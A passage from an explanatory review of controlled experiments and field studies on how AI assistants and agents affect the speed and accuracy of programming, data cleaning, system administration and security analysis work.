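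No group with an assistant completed significantly more tasks than the group without one, even though three of the models cut the time per task. Participants completed an average of 3.6 tasks at about 6 minutes each, which accounts for only 21 or 22 minutes of the 35-minute session. Much of the remaining time must have gone on unfinished tasks, which the average time per task excludes. Mozannar and colleagues think the session was too short for the time saved to add up to another completed task. People with an assistant did attempt more tasks.

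### A 2026 experiment, and a gap

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, studied 76 developers, mostly recruited from university courses. They let 62 use any AI assistant they liked, and ChatGPT was the most popular choice. Each developer had 25 minutes for one of two tasks. The Python task was to manage a GitHub organisation by script, for example by inviting an owner and creating ten repositories (folders for shared code). The Java task was to set up a database and use it to answer business questions. The Python task in particular resembles the scripts administrators write to avoid repeating the same clicks on a web page.

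| Job | Group | Finished every step | Got every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | With AI | 22 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Python | Without AI | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Java | With AI | 10 of 31 | 2 of 31 |
| Java | Without AI | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The assisted group clearly got further. All 22 people who finished the Python job were in that group, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 times if AI made no difference. The evidence that AI helped people produce correct work is much weaker. All eight people who got the whole Python job right were also in the assisted group, but it was the larger group, so chance alone would produce that result about 13% of the time.

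Neither comparison isolates the effect of the assistant, because the groups were different to begin with. Wu and colleagues put people in the unassisted group if they had rarely or never used AI for programming. They may differ from the assisted group in other ways, such as how much they program or how familiar they are with new tools. The comparison within the assisted group is more informative. Of the 22 people who finished the Python job with AI, 14 had at least one step wrong.

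A search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 that timed people writing shell commands or short administrative scripts with and without an assistant. Older reviews suggest that this gap is long-standing. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic* (Etsenake and Nagappan, 2024) collected 88 studies of people programming with language models and grouped them by aim. Four were about data science and three about embedded systems (the small computers inside other devices), but the list has no category for the shell or system administration.

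Some newer experiments no longer include people working without AI. In April and May 2025, *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) had each participant spend 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, a coding agent. This design can show which tool works better, but not how much time either saves over working by hand.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the six experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Assistant | What the others could use | Time per task with AI | Finished or correct work |
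|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Plug-in offering snippets | Web search | No clear change | No clear change |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Early Copilot | IntelliSense and web search | 10% less, not significant | 19 of 24 finished, against 22 of 24 |
| Peng and colleagues | Early Copilot | Web search | 56% less | No clear change |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three Google features | The same editor without AI | 21% less, not significant after adjustment | 93 of 96 finished overall |
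| Mozannar and colleagues | Completion or chat | Editor only | From 20% less to 3% more, depending on the model | No clear change |
| Wu and colleagues | Participants' own choice | Anything but AI | Fixed limit of 25 minutes | 10 of 62 fully correct, against 0 of 14 |

None of these experiments varied how familiar the task was while keeping everything else the same, so they do not settle whether an assistant saves the most time on unfamiliar work, as many people expect. The plug-in made no clear difference to people working in areas they knew. But unfamiliarity could also make an assistant harder to use. Two of the five failures with early Copilot happened because participants did not know the relevant libraries or how to use the editor's debugging tools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found no significant time saving when professional engineers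 used AI to learn a new library, and those engineers later scored lower on a quiz about it. For routine scripting, the most promising case may be partly familiar work, where someone knows what the command should do and would recognise the right one, but cannot remember how to write it.

The results for freelancers and Google's engineers conflict on how programming experience affects the speedup. Experience with AI may matter more. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), habitual AI users who had an assistant finished their first task about 60% faster than developers without one. At Google, however, engineers who often used AI tools did not gain significantly more speed than those who rarely used them.

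The weakest model in RealHumanEval saved participants no time, and participants took roughly as long with completion as with chat when both used the same model. None of the six experiments tested a coding agent separately. An agent removes some of the work that slowed participants down, such as describing the data and pasting in error messages. It could therefore save more time than participants saved in any of these experiments, at least on jobs where the user can tell whether the result is right.

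### What a clean task leaves out

In all of these experiments, participants were told what the program should do. The scatter plot task, for example, specified the size of the picture, the format of the dates and the title. Someone who wants to rename four hundred scanned letters by date has to decide such details alone, and may not consider that two letters could have the same date until one file has overwritten the other. An assistant might ask how to handle duplicate dates, or it might guess without saying so. Experiments with fully specified tasks can't test which of these happens.

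Automatic tests also made the work easier, because the freelancers, Google's engineers and the participants in RealHumanEval could find out immediately, and with almost no effort, whether their code was acceptable. Someone counting the addresses in a log usually has no such test and has to read the command, try it on a few lines or trust it. The experiments also ended when the code was finished, so they leave out L, the time lost later to missed errors.

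*Echoes of AI* did follow the code further, by having a second developer work on it. The best estimate was that the second developer took 13% less time if the first had used AI, but the plausible range ran from 46% less to 33% more. That range is too wide to show whether the second developer saved as much time as the first, saved less or took longer.

Even the shortest tasks in these experiments were long compared with writing a one-line command. The average task in RealHumanEval took about six minutes, and the web server task took more than an hour even with Copilot. A percentage measured on tasks this long does not apply to a command that takes one minute to type. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) notes that controlled comparisons have covered few tasks and few outcomes. Anyone who wants a figure for shell commands still has to estimate it with the formula.

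## Experiments on cleaning and combining data

The most direct test of an AI assistant on data wrangling took place in spring 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports that consultants with ChatGPT got much further with a data-cleaning task than those without it, but that hardly anyone reached the right answer. Other researchers have tested whether people do better when a tool shows its work in steps they can check and change.

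### The consultants' task

The job was to write Python code that would find the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period. The data came in two files, with information about customers, orders and products. The code had to do the following:

1. Read both files into tables.
2. Split columns that held several pieces of information.
3. Convert columns to types that Python could filter, such as dates instead of text.
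4. Detect junk values and remove them, along with missing ones.
5. Join the two tables.
6. Select the right period and calculate the averages.

This task resembles the join of orders and customers described at the start, with cleaning added. The researchers supplied detailed guidelines on missing, junk and duplicate data, to test whether people could write working code rather than whether they knew how to clean data. As in the timed programming experiments, participants did not have to work out the specification themselves.

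Wiles and colleagues randomly divided 986 consultants into two equal groups. Of these, 573 started the tasks and 487 completed two, 260 of them with ChatGPT and 227 without. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. Each person was randomly assigned two of three tasks, which covered data cleaning, statistics and prediction, and had up to 90 minutes for each. The ChatGPT group first had 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to put technical problems to it. The control group was trained to use Google, Stack Overflow and similar sites, and could not use ChatGPT. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists also did tasks from the trial without AI.

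The assistant ran on GPT-4. According to BCG's own article about the trial, *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), the assistant included ChatGPT's data analysis feature, which can run code on files the user uploads. The researchers designed the tasks so that participants who relied on ChatGPT alone would get a wrong answer.

BCG's data scientists wrote the study's tasks with the economic research team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of the authors had worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles, an academic at Boston University, was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues told participants that OpenAI would receive their data only in aggregate (*Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*). The researchers registered their plans in advance and assigned access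 to ChatGPT at random, so these ties are more a reason to be careful about the choice of tasks and the wording of the conclusions than to doubt the difference between the groups.

### Most of the steps, but rarely the right answer

The researchers divided the coding task into ten steps, weighted them by difficulty and compared each person's score with the data scientists' average. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 percentage points below the data scientists, and consultants without it scored 63 points below, a difference of 49 points. People with ChatGPT were also more likely to hand something in, which could have distorted the comparison, but after adjusting for this, the researchers still found a gain of 47 to 56 points.

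The final answers were much worse than the scores suggest. Of the 300 people who submitted work on this task, 167 had ChatGPT and 133 did not. Only five people, all with ChatGPT, named all five customers correctly. If ChatGPT made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance that all five people had it. The other 162 people with ChatGPT (97%) had a wrong or unfinished answer, although on average they had done most of the steps correctly. Wiles and colleagues had planned to use the final answer as their main measure, but switched to the share of correct steps because so few people got the answer right.

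Nearly correct work may be of little use to someone who wants a list of customers, since a mistake in one step can change the names on it. But the score also falls when people run out of time, so it does not show how many of the 162 thought they had the right answer. Wiles and colleagues also do not report how many of the data scientists got all five names.

The table shows how far each group fell short of the data scientists in each part of the task, in percentage points.

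| Part of the task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps of cleaning | 26 | about 6 | 20 |
| Missing, junk and duplicate values | 64 | about 20 | 44 |
| Joining and filtering | 82 | about 8 | 74 |

The gain was largest for joining and filtering, partly because many people in the control group never got that far. Sack and colleagues say that these participants often did little more than open the files and clean the first messy columns. People using ChatGPT still fell furthest short in handling bad values, perhaps because an assistant can easily supply the syntax of a join but somebody still has to notice which values are bad.

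The assisted consultants did 14 points worse than the data scientists on this task, with a confidence interval from about 30 points worse to 2 points better. The interval is wide mainly because only 31 data scientists did the coding task. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants did as well as the data scientists because the interval includes zero, but it also includes much worse performance.

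People with ChatGPT took modestly less time, averaging 8.9 minutes (11%) less than the control group's 78.5 minutes, with an interval from 5% to 18%. The 90-minute limit probably hid part of the difference, since it cut short the slowest people. Sack and colleagues add that the assisted group was about 10% faster than the data scientists. The main benefit was that people got more done. The ChatGPT group reached 86% of the data scientists' score in about 70 minutes, while the control group reached 37% in about 78. The ChatGPT group therefore did roughly 2.6 times as much correct work per hour.

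These figures don't measure how much time ChatGPT would save over the consultants' usual practice, because the task required Python and the consultants normally clean data in Excel or Alteryx, a program for preparing data without code. Someone who knows Excel well might have joined the two tables faster without Python or ChatGPT.

### Coding experience, learning and confidence

People gained a lot from ChatGPT whether or not they could code. The table gives scores on the coding task as a percentage of the data scientists' average. The figures for people who knew the basics follow from the researchers' regression estimates.

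| Coding experience | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never coded | 29% | 84% | 55 |
| Knew the basics | about 36% | about 78% | 42 |
| Could code | 44% | 95% | 51 |

Wiles and colleagues say that the least experienced people gained the most, but on this task the differences in gain are small enough to be due to chance. The pattern is clearer on the statistics task. Experience still affected how well people scored, since those who could code came within five points of the data scientists.

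Even the consultants who had never coded had experience cleaning data. Sack and colleagues point out that these consultants knew from Excel and Alteryx what correct output should look like, which helped them supervise ChatGPT. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of how people who have never cleaned a table by any method would perform.

One participant told the researchers, "I've become a coder now and I don't know how to code". After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, and the results also suggest that participants hadn't learned to code. About 35% of each group correctly answered the question on filtering rows in Python, and people who had done the coding task did no better than people who hadn't. The control group had spent up to 90 minutes searching the web and showed no sign of having learned more. A single question is a weak test of coding knowledge, and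 the participants didn't know they would be tested. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, scored lower after using AI.

The ChatGPT group also ended up with a less accurate idea of what ChatGPT could do. After the tasks, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of seven questions correctly. It almost always failed on four of them, including one about which cities in a table had an even-numbered population. The control group gave it a 74% chance on that question, and the ChatGPT group gave it 80%. On all four, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 10 percentage points more confident, although the two groups had been about equally confident before the tasks. But overconfidence did not clearly lower people's scores. Those who overrated ChatGPT at the start gained about as much from it on the coding task as everyone else.

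The 49-point gain is specific to GPT-4 and to a task the researchers designed around its limits. An assistant that could do the whole task alone might produce a larger gain.

### Breaking an analysis into steps

A chat assistant usually returns a whole script and its result at once, so a user who distrusts the result has to search the script for mistakes. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared such a tool with two alternatives, Stepwise and Phasewise. Stepwise divides the analysis into small steps. At each step it lists the model's assumptions, which the user can edit, and then writes and runs the code. Phasewise presents assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan for the whole job, then the code, and the user can edit all three.

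Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each of the three tools, all of which used GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers chose tasks and altered the data so that the model always made mistakes unless someone intervened. One task was to find the five best-rated Nivea products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands, and the ratings needed cleaning before the code could treat them as numbers.

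Participants felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise and said the work was easier to check and correct, but their results were no better than with the chat tool. In 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished when an error remained, even though the researchers had told them they were responsible for finding the model's mistakes. This happened 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise, differences that could easily be chance. The average time was about 9 minutes with the chat tool, 10 with Stepwise and 11 with Phasewise, and these differences were not significant either. The times are rough because participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

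After hints from the researcher, participants solved all but seven of the 108 tasks. They could usually get a correct result once they knew something was wrong, so noticing the error was the harder part.

### A tool that asks questions

Chen, Case and colleagues (2025), in *Dango*, had more success with a tool that asks what the user means. Dango writes data-wrangling scripts from a typed request, from edits the user makes to a table as a demonstration, or from both. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks it to delete rows with too many missing values, and Dango responds with a multiple-choice question about how many is too many. Another tool might pick a threshold without telling the user.

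The researchers tested three versions of Dango on 38 people, about a third of whom had little or no programming experience. Each person did one task with each version. The basic version gave a summary of each script, written by the language model. The second version replaced the summary with a list of steps in plain English. A set of fixed rules generated the steps from the script, and users could edit the steps directly. The full version added the questions.

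| Measure | Summary only | Editable steps | Steps and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | about 6 min 20 s | about 5 min 10 s | 3 min 30 s |
| Average number of attempts | 2.0 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| People whose first script was wrong | 57% | 49% | 34% |
| Average time to fix a wrong script | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 41 s | 2 min 25 s |

Chen and colleagues also measured a model error rate, which counted both wrong scripts and irrelevant questions. The rate was 0.65 with summaries, 0.59 with editable steps and 0.18 with the full version, which asked questions. Part of the drop may come from how they counted errors, because only the full version asked questions and most of them were relevant.

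In the formula for time with AI, the editable steps mainly reduced r, the time to repair an error, and the questions mainly reduced p, the chance of an error. Multiplying p by r gives an average repair time of about 2 minutes 20 seconds per task with summaries and 50 seconds with the full version. Less repair work accounts for roughly half of the time the full version saved compared with the summaries version. The rest may have come from typing fewer requests and reading simpler explanations.

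Experienced programmers took an average of 4 minutes 17 seconds and novices 5 minutes 32 seconds, a gap that chance could explain. The exception was a task that required running a statistical test and filtering the data by the result. People with more than five years' experience finished it in about 2 minutes, and everyone else took about 7. A plain-English list of steps may be enough to check a join, but it doesn't help much if the user has never come across the statistical test.

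Dango's results do not show how much time an assistant saves, because nobody did the tasks by hand or with an ordinary chat assistant. They also leave out the effects of missed errors. When a participant submitted a wrong script, the experimenter counted another attempt and the participant kept working, whereas at work the script would have been used.

Several differences could explain why Dango's users got faster and Kazemitabaar and colleagues' did not. Dango's questions directed users to doubtful points, while Stepwise and Phasewise listed assumptions and left users to find the bad ones. Phasewise in particular overwhelmed some users with information. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also hid the problems in the data, where questions about the wording of a request might not reveal them. Their study had only 18 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

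### Menus, requests and maps

Software that needs no code may also be an alternative to an AI assistant. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, tested this with interactive maps. Their program, cartokit, lets people choose data columns, colours and map types from menus. After every change, it updates both the map and the JavaScript code that draws it. The researchers compared cartokit with a version that also accepted typed requests, and with GitHub Copilot's web chat. That version and Copilot both used GPT-5.

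The 18 participants worked with map data, and 12 were professional data journalists. Half were experienced in JavaScript and half were close to beginners. With each tool, they had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post*.

| Tool | Finished | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Menus | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s |
| Menus and typed requests | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s |
| Copilot | 9 of 18 | More than 30 min |

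When people could use either menus or requests, they made only 6% of their changes by request, mostly to avoid repetitive work such as copying the style of one layer to another. With Copilot, they tended to ask for large changes at once, and a new version of the code sometimes broke something that had worked. One participant, who had already sized the symbols for power plants by capacity, asked for colours, and Copilot added them but removed the sizes. More than half of the participants at some point got code that displayed no map, and beginners could then tell Copilot little more than that it didn't work.

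The comparison favours cartokit, because the researchers built it specifically for maps and all the participants already knew similar software. A general assistant can also do many things that cartokit cannot, and making a map is only partly data wrangling. But the result suggests that describing a job in words can be slower than using a good menu-driven program that covers it.

Copilot's poor result is already out of date. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the same three maps to the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. It reproduced two of them from the written instructions alone, which Copilot had not managed before the study. It reproduced the third after two further prompts from a researcher. The runs took between 6 minutes 36 seconds and 20 minutes 36 seconds, excluding the time spent writing the instructions. The researchers expect people using an agent to come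 much closer to the results with menus.

The agent checked its work by taking screenshots of the map in a browser. Its one failure occurred because it had set up the browser in a way that could not display this map's data properly. Without a usable picture, it styled one layer wrongly, applied the wrong transformation to another and corrected neither mistake.

### When to look at intermediate results

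Looking at the data between steps takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it reveals an error that the user would miss in the final output, or makes an error quicker to fix. Both are likely when a job has several steps and the user can judge a table more easily than the code that made it. For example, if a table of 1,000 orders has 1,040 rows after a join, some orders probably now appear twice. The user could notice this from the row count, but the finished totals by region would look normal.

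All the participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment inspected intermediate tables to check the tool's work. One, who was ranking television dramas that had a single genre, saw in a summary of the column that some had the genre "Unknown", which the code would have counted as a genre. Some of the code made checking difficult because it overwrote each table with the next or calculated the final answer in one step, so several participants had the tool add intermediate output that they could check.

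Whether it is worth looking at the table after every step depends mostly on how much time a missed error wastes. Suppose a cleaning script has a 40% chance of containing an error, which wastes an hour if missed and takes four minutes to fix if caught. If looking at the table after every step raises the share of errors caught from 70% to 95%, it saves an average of 5.6 minutes, so it is worthwhile even if it takes two or three minutes. For a one-liner with a 15% chance of error, where a missed error wastes only five minutes and a caught one still takes four to fix, catching every error instead of 70% would save an average of less than three seconds, which is less than the extra time needed to run the pipeline one command at a time.

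Some people also prefer to see the final result first and go back only if it looks wrong. Participants who worked that way complained that the step-by-step tools made them approve a series of assumptions before they saw any output. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could attempt the whole task first and then let the user go through the steps. That would suit tasks where mistakes are obvious, such as when a map fails to appear, but not tasks where a wrong result looks reasonable.

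A visible result can also mislead people. An experienced programmer in the map study asked the model to colour precincts by the Democratic lead, but it coloured them by total votes. The map looked plausible, and the programmer did not notice the mistake.

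## Experiments with system administrators and security analysts

System administrators run an organisation's computers, accounts and networks, and security analysts investigate signs of break-ins. Both groups work with logs, scripts and shell commands every day, so trials with them are some of the closest evidence on everyday operations work. But in most of these trials, participants looked things up in graphical consoles and answered questions, and few had to write a command. The results are better evidence about finding and understanding information than about writing shell one-liners.

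### Troubleshooting sign-ins and devices

Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested Microsoft's Security Copilot with 181 freelancers. All of them could use two Microsoft web consoles, Entra for accounts and sign-ins and Intune for devices, which held the data of a simulated small organisation. A randomly chosen half also got Copilot, which is built into the consoles and can search and summarise their data.

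Participants had to find out why users could not sign in, how a device policy would affect the people it covered, and why a device broke the organisation's rules. Those with Copilot averaged 6.97 points out of 11, 34.53% more than the 5.18 averaged by those without it. Bono and Xu estimate that Copilot also cut the time needed to reach the same accuracy by 29.79%. Both effects depended heavily on the type of question.

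| Type of question | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Time at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0.67 of 3 | 1.66 of 3 | 61% less |
| Select all that apply | 2.71 of 4 | 3.30 of 4 | 24% less |
| Multiple choice | 1.80 of 4 | 2.01 of 4 | 25% more |

For one free-response question, participants had to summarize a user's sign-ins on a certain date to help an administrator find the problem. Copilot could collect those facts from the logs, while participants without it had to look for them page by page. An experienced administrator might have pulled the same records with a short PowerShell script, but the trial did not test that. A language model graded the answers by counting how many key facts each contained, so false statements did not lower the score.

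On the multiple-choice questions, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. After Bono and Xu removed 16 people who had got every question wrong, it was significant only at the weakest of the study's three levels. Copilot users were slower on these questions, partly because Copilot took longer to respond than the console's pages took to load. They spent much of the extra time on the first question, perhaps because they were still learning to use the tool. Without that question, there was no clear difference in time.

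A quarter of the people without Copilot said afterwards that they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT. Bono and Xu allowed this to measure what Copilot adds to the tools people already have. The gain over working without any AI was probably larger than the one they measured.

Just over half of the participants had a year or less of experience managing devices, and a third had a year or less managing accounts. The benefit from Copilot did not differ significantly between experienced and inexperienced participants. Participants could not change anything in the consoles, so a wrong diagnosis could not lock out a user or break a laptop.

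### Comparing times at equal accuracy

People who expect to get a question wrong may give up early, which makes their group look fast. Microsoft's researchers therefore estimate how long the unassisted group would have needed to do as well as the assisted group:

1. They take the people without the assistant and fit a straight line that relates each person's time to their score.
2. They use the line to predict how long this group would have taken to reach the assisted group's average score.
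3. They compare that prediction with the time the assisted group actually took.

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) used the same method in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, where the adjustment raised the time saving from 35% to the reported 43%. Without the agent, people took 61.86 minutes on average and scored 1.80 out of 4. With it, they took 40.40 minutes and scored 2.66. The 43% saving implies that the unassisted group would have needed about 71 minutes to score 2.66.

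The line compares different people, though, so it may not show how much better one person would do with more time, because skilled people can be both quick and accurate. On Bono and Xu's multiple-choice questions, unassisted people who took longer tended to score lower, so the method implies that the group would have needed less time to do better. On the free-response questions, the line had to reach a score two and a half times the unassisted average, so the 61% saving depends heavily on assuming that the line stays straight.

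Bono and Xu also calculate the uncertainty in the time savings by resampling only the unassisted people. This leaves out chance variation among the Copilot users and makes the savings look more certain than they are. The accuracy results don't depend on any of these assumptions and are more trustworthy.

### Agents for access rules and suspicious emails

Bono, Cheng and Lozano tested an agent that works on conditional access policies, the rules for who may sign in and under what conditions. They recruited 162 freelancers, most with more than three years' experience of managing accounts, and gave 79 of them the agent's suggestions. Each of the four jobs was worth one point.

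| Job | Score without agent | Score with agent | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two similar policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing basic policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| **Total** | **1.80** | **2.66** | **43%** |

The total score was 48% higher with the agent. The largest relative gain was in finding missing policies, but even with the agent, people earned less than half the marks.

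Bono and colleagues compared times for merging policies and adding users only among people who had answered correctly. This undoes part of the randomization, because fewer people succeeded without the agent, and those who did may have been unusually able or persistent. The groups also differed in experience from the start. Of the 83 people without the agent, 20 had between one and three years of experience, compared with 8 of the 79 with it. The researchers adjusted for this in the one measure where it made a significant difference, accuracy in merging policies.

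Microsoft designed the agent for these four jobs, so the trial measures how much it helps once somebody has chosen a suitable job for it. Such jobs are only part of an administrator's work.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how security analysts respond when an agent is wrong. Bono had 167 analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an agent's verdict on each email, with a short reason, and was told that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. Bono planted mistakes among the verdicts, including one malicious email per analyst that the agent appeared to have cleared. Analysts who saw the verdict missed that email 46% of the time, while analysts working without the agent missed such emails 17% of the time.

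The value of d in the formula for time with AI was therefore 0.54 for these mistakes, although similar analysts found 83% of the same threats unaided. An assistant could similarly mislead someone who asks whether a shell command is safe to run. The analysts were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept the agent's false alarms.

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent clears. Skipping them accounts for most of the trial's largest reported gain, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, but that figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. Analysts in the trial caught more than half of the threats the agent wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch any of these if analysts skipped the cleared emails.

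### Reading an attacker's scripts

Microsoft's earlier security trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), included a task much closer to scripting. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what an intruder's PowerShell scripts did in a simulated ransomware attack, and a random half had Copilot to help. The researchers ran the trial separately with 149 novices and 147 security professionals.

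| Group | Script score without Copilot | Script score with Copilot | Time at equal accuracy | Probability of such a time difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2.87 of 5 | 3.84 of 5 | 22.0% less | 0.01 |
| Professionals | 3.54 of 5 | 3.97 of 5 | 10.1% less | 0.15 |

Copilot made the professionals 12% more accurate at reading scripts, but did not clearly make them faster. The white paper's text reports a significant 14% time saving for them, which contradicts its table. The text and table also differ on the professionals' other time savings. The table is the better source because it gives a probability for each result.

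The script task contributed little to the professionals' overall saving of 23%. They saved far more time, 46%, on writing a summary of the attack, which they could copy from Copilot. They took 26% longer with Copilot on the shortest task, which was about how to respond to the attack. Edelman and colleagues think this is because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. That wait would also use up much of the time saved on a one-line command.

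Edelman and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice, because they designed the tasks around what Copilot can do. Participants received a script and a question about it, whereas an analyst at work must first notice which of many scripts deserves attention. The trial hardly tested whether Copilot helps with that. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools, and some of them might have read the scripts faster with those tools.

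### Microsoft's trials of its own products

Microsoft staff ran all of these trials, which tested Microsoft's own products. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of tasks, the scoring, the other group's tools or the selection of results to publish. The main concern is the tasks, which closely matched the products. The accuracy gains are probably real for those tasks, but they likely overstate the gain across an administrator's whole week.

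A study from outside Microsoft also found that AI helped, but it has similar weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two security alerts with or without a tool made by Dropzone AI. People with the tool were 45% and 61% faster on the two alerts, and 22% and 29% more accurate. Dropzone supported the project, although the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

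Studies of real work avoid artificial tasks, but they don't assign the tool at random. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adopting Security Copilot was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve a security incident. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that Copilot caused the fall, because the organisations chose whether to adopt it.

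*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches the logs for each security alert and drafts a report. The researchers had no product to sell. Two of them built the agent while working as analysts in a university's security centre for about 14 months, and experienced colleagues could use it during the last four. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of the time per alert, but the estimate relies on analysts' own accounts of how long the work took by hand.

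Banstola and colleagues concluded that analysts adopted the agent mainly because they could check its work easily. It laid out its evidence the way they would have, and the researchers later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This reduces c, the time spent checking. The agent could only read data, so a mistake could waste an investigation but not cause damage. None of these studies timed people using an agent that runs commands in a terminal, the kind Microsoft has rolled out to its own engineers.

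### Asking what a command does

Assistants can explain commands as well as write them. Pasting in a command and asking what it does takes seconds, whereas looking up every program and option in the manual may take many minutes. But an explanation can be harder to test than a command the assistant has written, which the user can try on a copy of their files. An analyst who finds a command that an intruder ran can safely run it to check the explanation only on an isolated machine.

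Security analysts ask for explanations far more often than for commands. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. It sorts the queries by purpose, and the table shows the categories closest to scripting.

| Purpose | Queries |
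|---|---|
| Understand or analyse a command | 861 |
| Write or understand code | 128 |
| Write a search query, often for logs | 72 |
| Understand a script | 44 |
| Judge whether a command is a threat | 25 |
| Write a command | 17 |

Analysts asked what a command meant in more than a quarter of all queries, and asked for a new command in about one in 180. This is partly because analysts investigate commands that other people have run. Administrators run their own, so they probably ask for new ones more often. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but understanding commands was still the most common purpose when the researchers excluded that person.

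Three-quarters of the conversations with more than one query had only two or three. In those with two, the median gap between them was two minutes. Only about 4% of all queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts wanted evidence and preferred to decide for themselves. The analysts may also have seen little point in asking for a verdict, since GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems and they were not allowed to give it confidential data.

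Lochner and Keplinger (2025) report in *Collaborative Intelligence* that about 40% of use went to understanding complex strings of text, such as commands. Lochner also worked on the CSIRO study, and both studies cover ten months of GPT-4 use at a security company, so the two results are not independent. Neither study shows that GPT-4's explanations were correct or saved time. Singh and colleagues note that one analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row.

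### How good the explanations are

An explanation that correctly describes each symbol in a shell command may still leave the reader unsure whether the command is harmful. *RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives two similar Bash commands that both open a network connection and redirect data through it. One checks whether a web server is working, and the other gives a stranger control of the machine.

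Deng and colleagues trained a model called Raconteur to explain shell commands and had 52 computer science students compare it with GPT-4 and two other general models. The students rated explanations of 20 ordinary and 20 malicious commands on a scale of 1 to 5. On ordinary commands, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than Raconteur for correctness and helping students understand the details. Raconteur scored highest on malicious commands, and on both kinds it was better at helping students judge a command's purpose. Students liked detailed, well-organised explanations with explicit warnings.

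These ratings show which explanations students found helpful, not whether they understood the commands or saved time. When judging correctness, the students had a reference answer, which an analyst at work wouldn't have.

In a separate test, Deng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to identify malicious commands from the explanations. It identified 79% of them from Raconteur's explanations and 60% from GPT-4's. A person might have done better, but the gap suggests that GPT-4's explanations often left out the information that mattered most.

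Newer models are better at this kind of work. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved more than 80% of the questions about how attackers run code, some of which involved extracting scripts hidden in documents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved less than 65%. On questions about how attackers avoid detection, for example by disguising code, the newer pair solved more than 70% and the older pair less than 55%. GPT-4's poor results on malicious commands are therefore weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

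For routine scripting, an explanation may be most useful as a check on a command the assistant has just written. Suppose a user wants a list of files not modified in the past hour, and the assistant writes a `find` command with `-amin +60`. The command runs and prints a believable list. The user could catch the mistake from an explanation that describes the files as "last accessed" more than 60 minutes ago, but only by reading closely enough to notice that "accessed" doesn't mean "modified".

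## Evidence from developers' real work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and stopped timing when the work was finished. At work, developers have their own tasks, often know the code well, and usually need a colleague's approval before their changes take effect. Two research groups have analysed randomized trials under these conditions, and others have studied records of developers' work before and after they started using AI. Nearly all of this evidence is about changes to shared code, so it applies only indirectly to routine scripting.

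### Completion tools at three companies

Cui and colleagues combined three trials that companies had run to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot, which was then a completion tool.

| Company | Developers | Start | Difference in access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 | A random half could use Copilot for eight months before the rest |
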